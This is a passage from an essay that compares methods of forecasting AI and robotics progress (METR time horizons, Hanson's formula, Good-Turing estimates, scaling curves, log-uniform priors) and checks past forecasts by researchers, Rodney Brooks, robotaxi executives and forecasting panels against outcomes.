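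Automatic scoring also overstates agents' performance. METR found that agents scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests did. A maintainer might reject code that passes every test.

METR has since tried a measure based on money, called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent achieves more for the money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR used interviews and an AI model's estimates to calculate that each further 1% cut took a person about 16 hours and cost roughly $2,500, most of it spent on ideas that failed.

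Six AI models then had up to $10,000 each per run to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from nothing to $3,300. The newer models could do some useful research, but only the cheaper part of it. The contest is scored automatically, which makes it tidier than most research. METR also calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

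Companies' records of their own work are the most direct evidence, and they give less support to the view that progress is fast. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares figures from inside OpenAI and Google with forecasts based on METR's chart. It finds that agents manage far shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts imply. The length of task that agents could complete with 80% success in OpenAI's internal work also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted.

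Four months is a short period for judging a trend, and the set of tasks was not fixed. Employees may give agents harder and vaguer jobs as the agents improve, which would hold the measured horizon down even while ability rises. Naam also compares real work partly with extrapolations, because METR has no reliable measurements of software horizons that long. But his explanation that real work is messier than test work agrees with what METR found when it changed its own tasks and scoring.

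## Estimating how much difficulty remains

Forecasters can use a doubling time to predict when a problem will be solved only if they also know how many doublings remain. If a robot's failure rate halves every year, for example, the date is predictable only if the rate keeps falling at that speed and nothing else stands in the way. They have tried several ways to estimate the remaining difficulty without assuming either condition.

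### Asking experts how far they have come

The economist Robin Hanson, who worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, set out a simple method in 2012 in *AI Progress Estimate*. He asked people who had spent twenty years in a branch of AI what share of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time. If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in T years and keeps the same pace, the time left is

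T(1 − f) / f.

Hanson guessed that his own field had come 5% to 10% of the way in twenty years, which gives 180 to 380 more years. He then asked researchers he met at conferences the same question. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists their answers. Some appear below, with the time left calculated by the formula.

| Field | Expert and year | Progress in 20 years | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|
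| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 380 |
| Language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 80 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | More than 1,980 |
| Early visual processing | Timothy Meese, 2014 | 5% | 380 |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | 380 |

Hanson asked people to judge each field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier. Otherwise they might define the field by the problems researchers had since solved, which would make progress look fast. This sensible rule guards against the shifting definitions that Brooks complains about.

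AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, applied the formula to two sets of answers in *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI). Hanson's sample of about 15 people gave a median of 372 years, counted from 2020. A larger 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, with 107 usable answers, gave 36 years. That survey let respondents measure progress from when they entered their field. Answers from the eight respondents with at least twenty years in their field gave a median of 142 years, while answers from those with less than ten years gave 24.

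AI Impacts offers two explanations for this pattern. Progress may have sped up, in which case the veterans' averages included some slow early decades, or newcomers may overrate the advances they witnessed. Two-thirds of the 2016 respondents thought progress was accelerating, which supports the first explanation, though most of those respondents were relative newcomers themselves.

### A straight line on the wrong scale

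The usual reply to Hanson is that progress may work like compound interest. Suppose someone invests $1,000 at 10% a year and wants $1 million. After 48 years the account holds about $100,000, a tenth of the target, and Hanson's formula predicts another 435 years. The account actually reaches $1 million in another 24. Reaching the target takes three tenfold increases, and two of them happened in the first 48 years. If progress is measured that way, the saver is two-thirds of the way there, and the same formula correctly predicts 24 more years.

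Computing power makes the problem worse for long forecasts. If the computing power available to AI researchers grew a thousandfold in the twenty years the experts judged, then 372 more years at that pace would multiply it by about 10⁵⁶, which is physically impossible. Unless computing power was never the main obstacle, an extrapolation that depends on such growth is probably wrong about how much progress each thousandfold increase brings.

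These estimates can now be roughly checked against the fourteen years that followed. Extending Cardie's 20% in a straight line, at one percentage point a year, puts language processing at about 33% in 2026. Researchers in 1993 wanted programs that could translate, summarise and answer questions, and it is hard to argue that current language models are only a third of the way there. In 2012, Hanson was impressed by a program that described short videos in sentences, although judges found only 26.7% of its descriptions true. The older Google model in METR's comparison answered 81.7% of questions about short videos correctly. The tests differ, but the change looks much larger than the 3.5% to 7% of the remaining distance implied by Hanson's rate.

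Robotic grasping is harder to judge. Extending Dollar's estimate in a straight line would put it below 1.6% of the way today, but Dollar had noticed progress speeding up, which doesn't support a straight line. Since his estimate, Physical Intelligence's π0.7 has folded shirts with arms that were new to the task. Levine would probably call that far more than 1.6% of the way, while Brooks might not. No instrument measures the percentage, so neither could prove the other wrong.

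The compound-interest reply doesn't always favour the optimists, though. Suppose a robot took five years to go from never succeeding to succeeding 90% of the time, and its users need 99.999%. Measured by success rate, it has covered nine-tenths of the distance, and the formula predicts less than seven more months. Measured in nines of reliability (90% is one nine, 99% is two), it has covered one-fifth, and the formula predicts another twenty years. If each nine takes the same work, as Karpathy believes, twenty years is the better estimate. Hanson's method therefore depends on choosing a scale on which progress is steady, and a forecaster who could do that could probably work out the percentage without asking experts.

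### Obstacles that nobody can see yet

All of this assumes that today's successes are steps toward the goal. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the term "first-step fallacy" for treating every improvement in a computer program as a step toward human-like intelligence. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. The monkey does get closer, and a chart of its height would show a good trend, but reaching the moon takes a rocket, and climbing doesn't lead to one. Hubert Dreyfus thought the unexpected obstacle for AI was common sense.

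The objection holds when a system succeeds by a method that cannot reach the goal. Chess programs reached champion strength by searching through moves, and improving that search did not help robots navigate a kitchen. The objection fails when the same method keeps working on new kinds of problems with less and less additional effort.

One test of whether progress on current tasks leads toward harder ones is whether robots' earlier training helps them with new chores. When Physical Intelligence attempted Holson's chores, its robots did most of them with that training and none without it. *ScaleVLA* (2026) tested whether general knowledge of pictures and text helps too, by attaching robot controls to vision-language models of different sizes. The largest, with 552 billion parameters, inserted a real charger more reliably than one with 2 billion. The larger models helped most where robot data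 were scarce or contact had to be precise.

These results count against the fallacy for short household chores. They don't show that cameras and more data can replace a sense of touch, and Brooks expects the lack of touch to be the obstacle. To show that, a robot would have to pass something like the closed-bag test with the current approach and no new sensors.

Steve Newman, a software engineer, makes a different argument in *The AI Progress Paradox* (2023). He accepts that progress is real but thinks that solving part of a problem reveals more work to do. A self-driving car that can't stay in its lane never gets far enough to encounter windblown rubbish. Once it can handle rubbish, it drives enough miles to encounter fire crews. Newman knew of nobody who had predicted that people would disable driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, or that a Cruise robotaxi would drive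 into wet concrete. He says cancer research went the same way. Doctors learned that they were dealing with many diseases when drugs worked for one patient and failed for another.

Discovering new problems can greatly lengthen the work that remains. Suppose engineers have a list of 100 known problems and solve ten a year, so they appear to need ten years to finish. If they also discover eight new problems a year, the list shrinks by only two a year, and they need fifty years.

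Newman's argument is strongest in open domains, where overcoming one obstacle reveals another, and hardly applies to closed ones such as chess. It also gives no reason to think that the goal will always stay out of reach. Newman wrote that self-driving cars were "still not ready for prime time", and three years later Waymo had a large commercial service. New obstacles did appear, including construction zones on freeways, but the company had solved enough of the old ones to carry paying passengers every day. Newman allowed for this, noting that particular applications often turn out not to require solving the full problem and can be solved unexpectedly fast.

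A company could find out whether the work left is still growing by comparing how many new kinds of failure it meets per million miles with how many it fixes.

### Counting what has been seen once

Statisticians have a way of estimating how much remains unseen. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it while trying to break the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. The Good-Turing estimate is

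chance that the next event is of an unseen kind ≈ N₁ / N,

where N is the number of events so far and N₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once.

Suppose a robotaxi company has logged 10,000 events in which a car could not interpret a situation. Its engineers sort them into 400 kinds, 120 of which appear only once. The chance that the next event will be of a new kind is then about 120/10,000, or 1.2%, because each of those 120 events would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 9,999.

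The number of kinds on the list matters less than how many of them were seen only once. Another company might also have 400 kinds in 10,000 events, but only ten that it had seen just once. The chance that its next event would be of a new kind would be 0.1%, so its list would be much closer to complete. If the first company's cars met a confusing event once every 1,000 miles and drove 4 million miles a week, about 48 of their 4,000 events each week would be of kinds missing from the log.

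*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's average squared error is at most about 0.62/N. For 10,000 events, the typical error is therefore no more than 0.8 percentage points, whatever the mix of common and rare kinds. This guarantee depends on the events being independent and the conditions that produce them staying the same. When seven Waymo cars drove into the same kind of closed lane on one day, a log would have recorded seven events instead of one, so N₁ would have left out a kind that should have counted as seen once. A move to a snowier city would also make the estimate out of date.

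The estimate also depends on how the engineers define a kind of event. If they file everything with cones under "construction", few kinds will appear only once, and the estimate will be reassuringly low. If they separate night from day and three cones from four, nearly every event will be the only one of its kind, and the estimate will be high. The estimate also doesn't measure harm, so a new kind of blown plastic bag counts as much as a new way of hitting a pedestrian.

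A system can also fail to handle a kind of event it has already seen. Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes after engineers knew about the problem. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) partly addresses this by also counting conditions that a system has met fewer than a chosen number of times, since a learned model usually needs several examples. The estimate can also mislead if a company checks it every day and launches as soon as it looks good, because it may look good that day by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a version of the estimate that stays valid however often the company checks it.

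The shape of the long tail affects how fast the chance of a surprise falls. Suppose the tenth most common kind of event is a hundredth as common as the first, and the hundredth is a ten-thousandth as common. The chance of a surprise then falls with the square root of the number of events, so cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times as many events. If the rarer kinds are more common than that, it takes even more events. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if the tail is heavy enough, a company may be unable to afford to find enough of the unknown hazards before launch, even if everything it has found suggests the car is safe.

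### Extending a learning curve

Machine-learning researchers usually estimate remaining work by training the same kind of model on more and more data and plotting the errors. The points often lie close to a power law,

error = A × D^(−a) + E,

where D is the amount of data, a is the steepness of the curve, and E is a floor that more data cannot remove. If E is zero, cutting the error tenfold takes 10^(1/a) times as much data. For a = 0.3 that is about 2,150 times.

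*Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) collects such curves from 327 papers on robot learning. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) measures one for driving, using up to 4 million examples and comparing the model's planned path with the path a human driver took. The last two columns follow from the published exponents.

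| What the curve measures | Exponent | Data to halve the error | Data to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots' failure rate, median of 131 curves | −0.217 | 24 times | 41,000 times |
| Failure rate of real robots, mean | −0.357 | 7 times | 630 times |
| Robots' failure rate on unfamiliar tasks, mean | −0.155 | 87 times | 2.8 million times |
| Error in a car's planned path | −0.188 | 40 times | 210,000 times |

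Small differences in the exponent greatly change how much data is needed. Sartor and Thompson's 95% interval for unfamiliar tasks runs from −0.216 to −0.094, so a tenfold cut could take anywhere from 43,000 to more than 40 billion times the data. Most of the studies behind these averages had few data points and covered only a tenfold range of data. The averages also leave out the 13% of curves with exponents outside the range from −1 to 0. Sartor and Thompson call reliability above 99% "particularly challenging", and the best success rates from each study they collected averaged only 67%.

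Even a well-measured trend can change as models grow. *RoboJEPA* (2026) fitted several formulas to models with up to 2 billion parameters that predict the results of a robot's movements, then tested the formulas on models with 4 and 8 billion. An ordinary power law's errors were two to three times as large as those of a formula whose exponent changes with computing power, even though the largest test model was only four times the size of the largest model used for fitting.

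The floor is just as hard to see in advance. If a model has a 10% error rate and an exponent of −0.3, ten times the data will reduce its error to 5.0% with no floor, or 5.3% with a floor of 0.5%. That difference is too small for a normal test to detect, but with the floor, the model will never reach 99.9% success however much data it gets.

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo study based on 447,000 hours of driving, found that the number of failed drives in simulation fell as a power of the computing power used in training, plus a constant. A drive failed if the software caused a collision or travelled much further, or less far, than a human driver had. The researchers could not tell whether the constant came from the unpredictability of traffic or from their own set-up, which gave the model a simplified description of the scene.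 They also warned that establishing a true power law would take a far wider range of computing power.

Zheng and colleagues had less encouraging results. In their simulated drives, safety scores rose quickly at first, but the gains slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 examples, although the planned paths kept getting closer to the human ones. The slowdown may be partly an illusion, because they tested only 100 simulated drives and plotted safety on an ordinary scale, on which even a perfect power law seems to flatten. Their explanation is still plausible: once a car follows the human path to within a few centimetres, following it more closely prevents few crashes.

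### The kind of data matters more than the amount

Collecting more driving data usually adds more examples of situations that are already common. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of more than 8,000 hours from over ten countries, in which 91.8% of the driving was lane-keeping and 5% took place on snow or ice. Doubling such a dataset would mostly add more lane-keeping.

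Zheng and colleagues picked two types of situation that their model handled badly and doubled the number of examples of each, without enlarging the whole set. The model's path error in those situations fell by 9.7% to 16.9%. According to their curve, doubling all the data would cut the average error by about 12%. A few hundred or thousand well-chosen examples therefore helped about as much in those situations as a couple of million ordinary ones would. However, a company can only do this for problems it already knows about, and the Good-Turing estimate measures how many are still unknown.

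The same lesson appears in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), a Tsinghua University study of robot arms that reports more than 15,000 trials on real robots. The error fell as a power law in the number of different rooms and objects in the training data. But beyond about 50 demonstrations in each room, more made little difference. After training in 32 rooms, each with its own object, robots succeeded at four simple tasks, such as folding a towel, about 90% of the time in rooms they had never seen. Four people collected the data for two of those tasks in one afternoon.

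From this curve, the group predicted that a robot would need 1,191 pairs of rooms and objects to score 0.99 at placing a computer mouse on its pad. It had scored 0.93 with 32 pairs, which implies an exponent of roughly −0.5, much steeper than the average in Sartor and Thompson's collection. Even at that rate, reaching 0.999 on this one task would take around 100,000 pairs.

A better model can save much of this work. When the Tsinghua group replaced the small version of its vision network with the large one, the robot's score at pouring water rose from 0.66 to 0.90 with the same data. That cut the error by a factor of 3.4. At an exponent of −0.5, achieving the same cut with more data would have taken about 12 times as many rooms. A learning curve therefore estimates the work left for one method, but is little help in predicting how soon someone will find a better one.

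Robot companies are collecting data very quickly. In November 2025 Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of people and robots handling objects, growing by more than 10,000 hours a week. The company says its errors follow a power law but does not give the exponent in the text. Its next model, five months later, used half a million hours. If the exponent is −0.3, cutting that model's errors tenfold would take about a billion hours of data. Collecting that much would take roughly 2,000 years at 10,000 hours a week, or about five years if the total keeps doubling every five or six months, as it nearly did between the two models. The two totals fit steady collection and exponential growth equally well, so they can't settle the compound-interest argument.

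### Problems with no curve to extend

Some problems give no partial results to plot. Researchers either have a robot hand with a human-like sense of touch or they don't, and nobody knows whether that needs twice the work done so far or a thousand times. For such cases the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a log-uniform prior, which is a starting assumption that gives every doubling of total effort the same chance of success. If p is the chance that the problem will be solved by the time total effort has grown from x to y, then

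chance that the next doubling succeeds = p × log 2 / log(y / x).

Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance of success before total effort has grown a thousandfold. That is about ten doublings, so if the chance is spread evenly, each doubling has an 8% chance of bringing success. How long a doubling takes depends on how fast the field is growing. If researchers have worked at a constant rate for forty years, the next doubling takes another forty. If the work done each year has long been growing by 20% a year, total effort doubles in less than four years.

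The assumption is reasonable for someone who doesn't know even roughly how hard a problem is, because it favours no particular size. It also explains why decades of failure are weaker evidence than they seem. If most of the effort in a field's history came in the last few years, the earlier decades tested only whether the problem could be solved with relatively little effort.

The formula's weakness is that p and y are both guesses, and its answer is only as good as they are. The upper limit also makes the formula give an oddly high chance of success, 29%, to the tenth doubling after nine have failed. This happens because the prior puts most of its probability below a thousandfold, and only one doubling remains before that limit. A sensible person who had watched nine doublings fail would probably raise the limit.

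### Five methods and one robot

Physical Intelligence's π0.7 fails at about 30% of new tasks. For a robot to succeed at unfamiliar household chores 99 times in 100, that failure rate would have to fall about thirtyfold.

| Method | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's formula | Legault's 5%, or Dollar's under 1% | 380 years, or more than 1,980, from the mid-2010s |
| Unseen obstacles | Touch may or may not be necessary | No number, but a reason to distrust the others |
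| Good-Turing | A log of failures in many homes, sorted by kind | The chance that the next failure is new, but no date |
| Learning curve | Exponent of −0.357 (real robots) or −0.155 (unfamiliar tasks) | 14,000 times the data, or 3.4 billion times |
| Log-uniform prior | 80% chance within a thousandfold effort, growing by 20% a year | 8% chance in the next four years |

Hanson's formula deserves the least weight here. It estimates the distance to human ability in general, which is further off than 99% success at chores, and its forecasts for language have already been poor.

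The learning curve uses the best evidence, but its two estimates of how much more data is needed are very far apart. Starting from half a million hours, 14,000 times as much data could arrive in between six and seven years if the total kept doubling every five or six months. Collecting 3.4 billion times as much would mean recording everything that everyone alive does for more than twenty years. If the curve for unfamiliar tasks is the right one, producing this robot will take a better method, not just more data of the present kind.

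Levine's five-year estimate for a robot that can run a household therefore depends on the curve for unfamiliar tasks becoming much steeper as robots learn from more varied experience. Physical Intelligence's success with new chores suggests this may be happening, but the company hasn't published a curve showing by how much. Brooks's forecast requires only that the old curve continue, or that touch prove as necessary as he thinks. We can't use the log-uniform prior to choose between them, because anyone who shares Levine's optimism would set the upper limit far below a thousandfold, which would raise the chance that the next doubling is enough.

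## Checking past forecasts against what happened

The dates in Levine's and Brooks's forecasts have not arrived yet, but people have made similar forecasts for decades, and the dates of many have passed. These older forecasts are worth checking if they gave a date, if an outsider can tell whether the event happened, and if whoever collected them kept the failures as well as the successes. A forecast is too fast if the event comes later than predicted, and too slow if it comes earlier.

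### The 2016 survey of researchers

In May and June 2016, 352 machine-learning researchers estimated when AI would match people at various tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gives median dates for 32 milestones, each based on answers from at least 24 people. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 article in Asterisk magazine, Scott Alexander judged which milestones AI had reached. The table shows some of them.

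| Milestone | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2019 | Not reached by 2023 |
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | Early 2020 | 2019 |
| Beat the best players at StarCraft 2 | 2022 | Not reached by 2023 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions using the web | 2026 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | 2023 |
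| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | Probably far too slow |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop worker | Early 2022 | Still not shown |
| Build any LEGO set from its instructions | Late 2024 | Apparently still not shown |
| Drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets | 2028 | Not yet due |

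Alexander counted six milestones that came earlier than the researchers expected and six that came later, and saw no consistent bias. However, his table seems to list eight that were late or overdue, three of them by a year or less. His forecast dates also differ from those of Grace and colleagues. He says the researchers correctly expected the history essay in 2023, while Grace and colleagues give the forecast as 2026. Grace and colleagues combined estimates of the year in which success became as likely as not with estimates of the chance of success by a given year. The second kind tended to imply later dates.

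Of the 32 median dates in the paper, 21 fall by the end of 2026. A median is the date by which an event is as likely as not to have happened, so if the forecasts were well judged, about ten or eleven of those 21 milestones should have been reached. Alexander had already counted ten by 2023. A judge today would probably add a few more, such as translating as well as a fluent amateur, which would mean the researchers expected slightly slower progress overall than there has been.

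The results differ by kind of task. AI could answer factual questions, write essays and program in Python one to four years earlier than the paper forecast. In mathematics, the researchers expected AI to match the best Putnam entrants in 2050 and to produce publishable theorems routinely in 2059. Although the International Mathematical Olympiad is a different contest, AI's gold medals there in 2025 make a 25-year wait for the Putnam hard to believe.

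Both physical milestones whose forecast dates have passed were late. Physical Intelligence's robot folds shirts, but nobody has shown it matching a shop worker's speed and quality, so the laundry forecast is more than four years overdue. The truck-driving forecast has another year to run, though California has barred the best-documented driverless fleet from its freeways. The street race may be an exception, because a robot has already run 100 metres faster than any person. Games don't fit a simple split between digital and physical tasks either, since the researchers were about right on poker but too optimistic about Angry Birds and StarCraft.

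Grace's team asked the same questions in summer 2022, mostly of different people, and the forecasts were much less accurate. Three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which by Alexander's account met five milestones that this panel had placed four to ten years away. The panel also expected AI to master poker in 2027, though it had already done so in 2019. The order in which the panel expected AI to reach the milestones had almost no relation to the actual order.

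Alexander suspects that people choose a delay that sounds reasonable, whatever year they are asked. Between the two surveys, the median forecast moved three years later, half as far as it would have if people had kept the same delay. If he is right, some of the 2016 panel's accuracy was luck.

### Brooks's predictions of January 2018

Brooks mostly predicted that things would happen "no earlier than" a given year. The table lists the predictions he has already judged about driverless cars and robots, leaving out those about electric and flying cars. The outcomes come from the comments in his January and summer 2026 reviews, with some additions from the evidence on Waymo.

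| Prediction | No earlier than | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway lane reserved for driverless cars | 2021 | Held |
| The same, with cars communicating and driving close together | 2024 | Held |
| Driverless taxis with fixed stops in a major US city | 2021 | Held |
| Such taxis in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Held |
| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Called early as held |
| Driverless package delivery in part of a major city | 2023 | Held |
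| Profitable garage where cars park themselves | 2023 | Held |
| Large city area closed to human drivers | 2027 | Called early as held |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere in part of a major city | 2032 | Arguably wrong by eight years |
| Laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 | Held, with a dispute over wording |
| Laboratory robot that carries a package from a van into a house | 2025 | Held |
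| The same robot in commercial use | 2028 | Called early as held |
| Robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | 2028 | Called early as held |

In total, twelve predictions held and one probably failed. That is a good record, but it is less impressive than it looks because a "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event happens before the given date. Someone who had predicted "not before 2100" for everything would have done as well so far. Brooks deserves credit mainly because many executives were promising the same things much sooner.

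Four of the twelve forecasts depended mostly on whether anyone tried. No city removed human drivers, and nobody built the special lanes or the garage. Brooks (2022), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, asked whether he deserved credit for his forecasts about the lanes and the garage when nobody was working on them. He still thought engineers could build both within a few years.

He also judged four predictions before their deadlines. The one about 50 cities looks safe, though less so than when he judged it. Waymo has expanded faster in 2026 than he expected, so it would have to grow three- or fourfold in 2027 to reach 50 cities, rather than the fivefold he had calculated.

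Brooks uses "hemming and hawing" for cases where something he said would take longer seems to have arrived, but people are helping behind the scenes. The main case is Waymo's taxi service. His 2018 wording didn't rule out remote advice, so it is fairer to count the 2032 prediction as a miss. A smaller problem is that he excludes small four-legged robots from his home robot prediction because they are unsafe around children and can't do anything useful in a house, when the prediction was only about getting around. His other reason for excluding them is relevant, since they often slip and can't open doors like a child can.

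A few of his predictions have deadlines, so they can show whether he was too optimistic. He expected some city to close an area to human drivers by 2031, and now says this is "in grave danger". He thinks he was a little too optimistic overall.

### Robotaxi promises

Executives did far worse. In 2017 Brooks copied a list of their predictions about self-driving cars from a website to show how exaggerated the promises were. By January 2026, 18 of the 20 had come due, and Brooks says none had come true. The total is uncertain because his 2022 review counts 23 predictions on the list. A judge who allows the cars to receive remote advice might count Waymo's service as a late success for some of the predictions.

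The table gives some specific promises, with outcomes as Brooks reports them except for Waymo's in 2026.

| Who and when | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors, 1939 | Autonomous cars by 1960 | None |
| Elon Musk, April 2019 | A million Tesla robotaxis by the end of 2020 | None |
| Elon Musk, 2025 | Robotaxis in six more metropolitan areas by the end of the year | No driverless service in any of them |
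| Elon Musk, October 2025 | 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year | Reduced a month later to doubling a fleet of about 30 |
| Waymo, for 2025 | Service in Austin and Atlanta | Both opened |
| Waymo, for 2026 | Five more cities, making ten | 13 or 15 metropolitan areas by November |

Waymo also made promises about the physical world, but it kept them. It was planning a year ahead for a service that already worked elsewhere, whereas Musk in 2019 was promising a million units of something that did not yet exist. The accuracy of a forecast may depend as much on how far ahead it is made and what the forecaster has already built as on the kind of task.

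### Where forecasting panels were too slow

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the group had assigned to the eventual results on three language-model benchmarks and at the Mathematical Olympiad.

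| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same forecasters expected climate technology to progress faster than it did. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, by a factor of at least 30. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple formula that extended the current trend.

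Another of the institute's panels forecast METR's 80% time horizon for software tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

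A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months. If the record doubled every 131 days, the rate METR had measured for the 50% horizon, it would reach about 5.8 hours by the end of December. The experts therefore expected progress to slow sharply, but within three weeks AI had made nearly all the gain they forecast for the year. AI had still not passed the 3.4-hour forecast in May, though, and the final result is uncertain because METR has trouble measuring the strongest models.

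Short-range benchmark forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the predictions of 421 volunteers, many of them junior AI professionals.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security | 62% | 82% |
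| OSWorld, operating desktop programs | 60% | 72.6% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Half of these volunteers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Even so, they underestimated progress on OSWorld, the test closest to perception and autonomy, and greatly underestimated revenue. The organisers contributed to the revenue error by giving them an out-of-date starting figure.

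### Where forecasters were too fast about software

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so that a year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months. The group later raised its estimate to about 75%, or 16 months.

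AI 2027 is a scenario, which isn't quite the same as a forecast. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, said on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but that they gave up some likelihood to make the story specific. The average also combines measures with different results. In a reply to a critic on Second Thoughts, someone who worked on the grading wrote that AI revenue was ahead of the scenario.

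Other people were much further off. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025 and rates it "mostly false". Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems that year, which didn't happen.

### Is the pattern real?

These records suggest that forecasters set their dates too late for text and mathematics and too early for tasks in the physical world. Some of that pattern comes from the dates they chose. If a task forecast for 2050 has already been done by 2026, we know the date was too late, but we can't know that it was too early until 2050 has passed. The 2016 researchers gave distant dates for hard mathematics and near ones for laundry and LEGO, so their mathematics forecasts could so far only have been proved too late.

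The pattern also depends on who made the forecasts. The worst forecasts about driving came from people with cars to sell or investors to attract, and Musk also expected software to advance faster than it did. The forecasts that underestimated progress on text came mostly from surveys and panels. A fair comparison needs the same people to answer both kinds of question, as they did in the 2016 survey and the 2022 panel. Both show the pattern, though the panel's physical questions were about hydrogen and carbon capture.

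The survey offers very little evidence about robots, because only two of its physical milestones have come due. Alexander scored 11 of the 21 milestones now past their dates as unreached, including both physical ones. Two milestones picked at random from the 21 would both be among those 11 about 26% of the time (11/21 × 10/20). If AI has since reached four of the other nine, the figure falls to 10%, which is still weak evidence.

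The successes aren't independent either. ChatGPT met five milestones at once, so those five forecasts failed for one reason. Brooks's 18 overdue promises likewise came from one wave of enthusiasm for driverless cars, so they are much weaker evidence than 18 separate mistakes would be.

Vague wording could change some of the scores. Grace and colleagues asked about folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop worker, but Alexander's table says "as well as the best humans". His article also lists transcribing speech as reached in one table and unreached in another. The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected machines to outperform people at every task in 45 years, but to be able to take over every occupation in 122 years. That difference in wording shifted the forecast by more than almost any error in the record.

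Forecasts about text usually concern what a model can do in a test, while forecasts about cars usually concern a service that many people can use. As Brooks argues, research and deployment move at different speeds. There is fairly strong evidence that people expect machines to be deployed in the physical world sooner than they are. Kapoor and MacDuffie (2017), in *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge*, found that electric cars also fell short of their advocates' hopes in 2016. There is much less evidence that people expect laboratory robots to gain new abilities sooner than they do.

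### How far a record should move a forecast

One way to use a record of past forecasts is to divide the time an event took by the time forecasters expected it to take. More than ten years after the 2016 survey, laundry has taken at least 1.9 times as long as the researchers expected, and LEGO at least 1.25 times. These minimums average about 1.6. Multiplying Levine's five years by 1.6 gives eight years, which would put his household robot in 2033.

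But two cases can't justify that much of a change. Levine also has evidence that nobody had in 2016, including robots that learn new chores from a few hours of data. Giving the old record a quarter of the weight and Levine's own estimate the rest puts the robot 5.75 years away, in the middle of 2031. The quarter is a judgement, and it should grow if more forecasts of this kind fail independently. The record is a better reason to widen the range of likely dates, especially on the late side, than to move the estimate, because laundry and LEGO are still unfinished and the true ratios could be much higher than 1.6.

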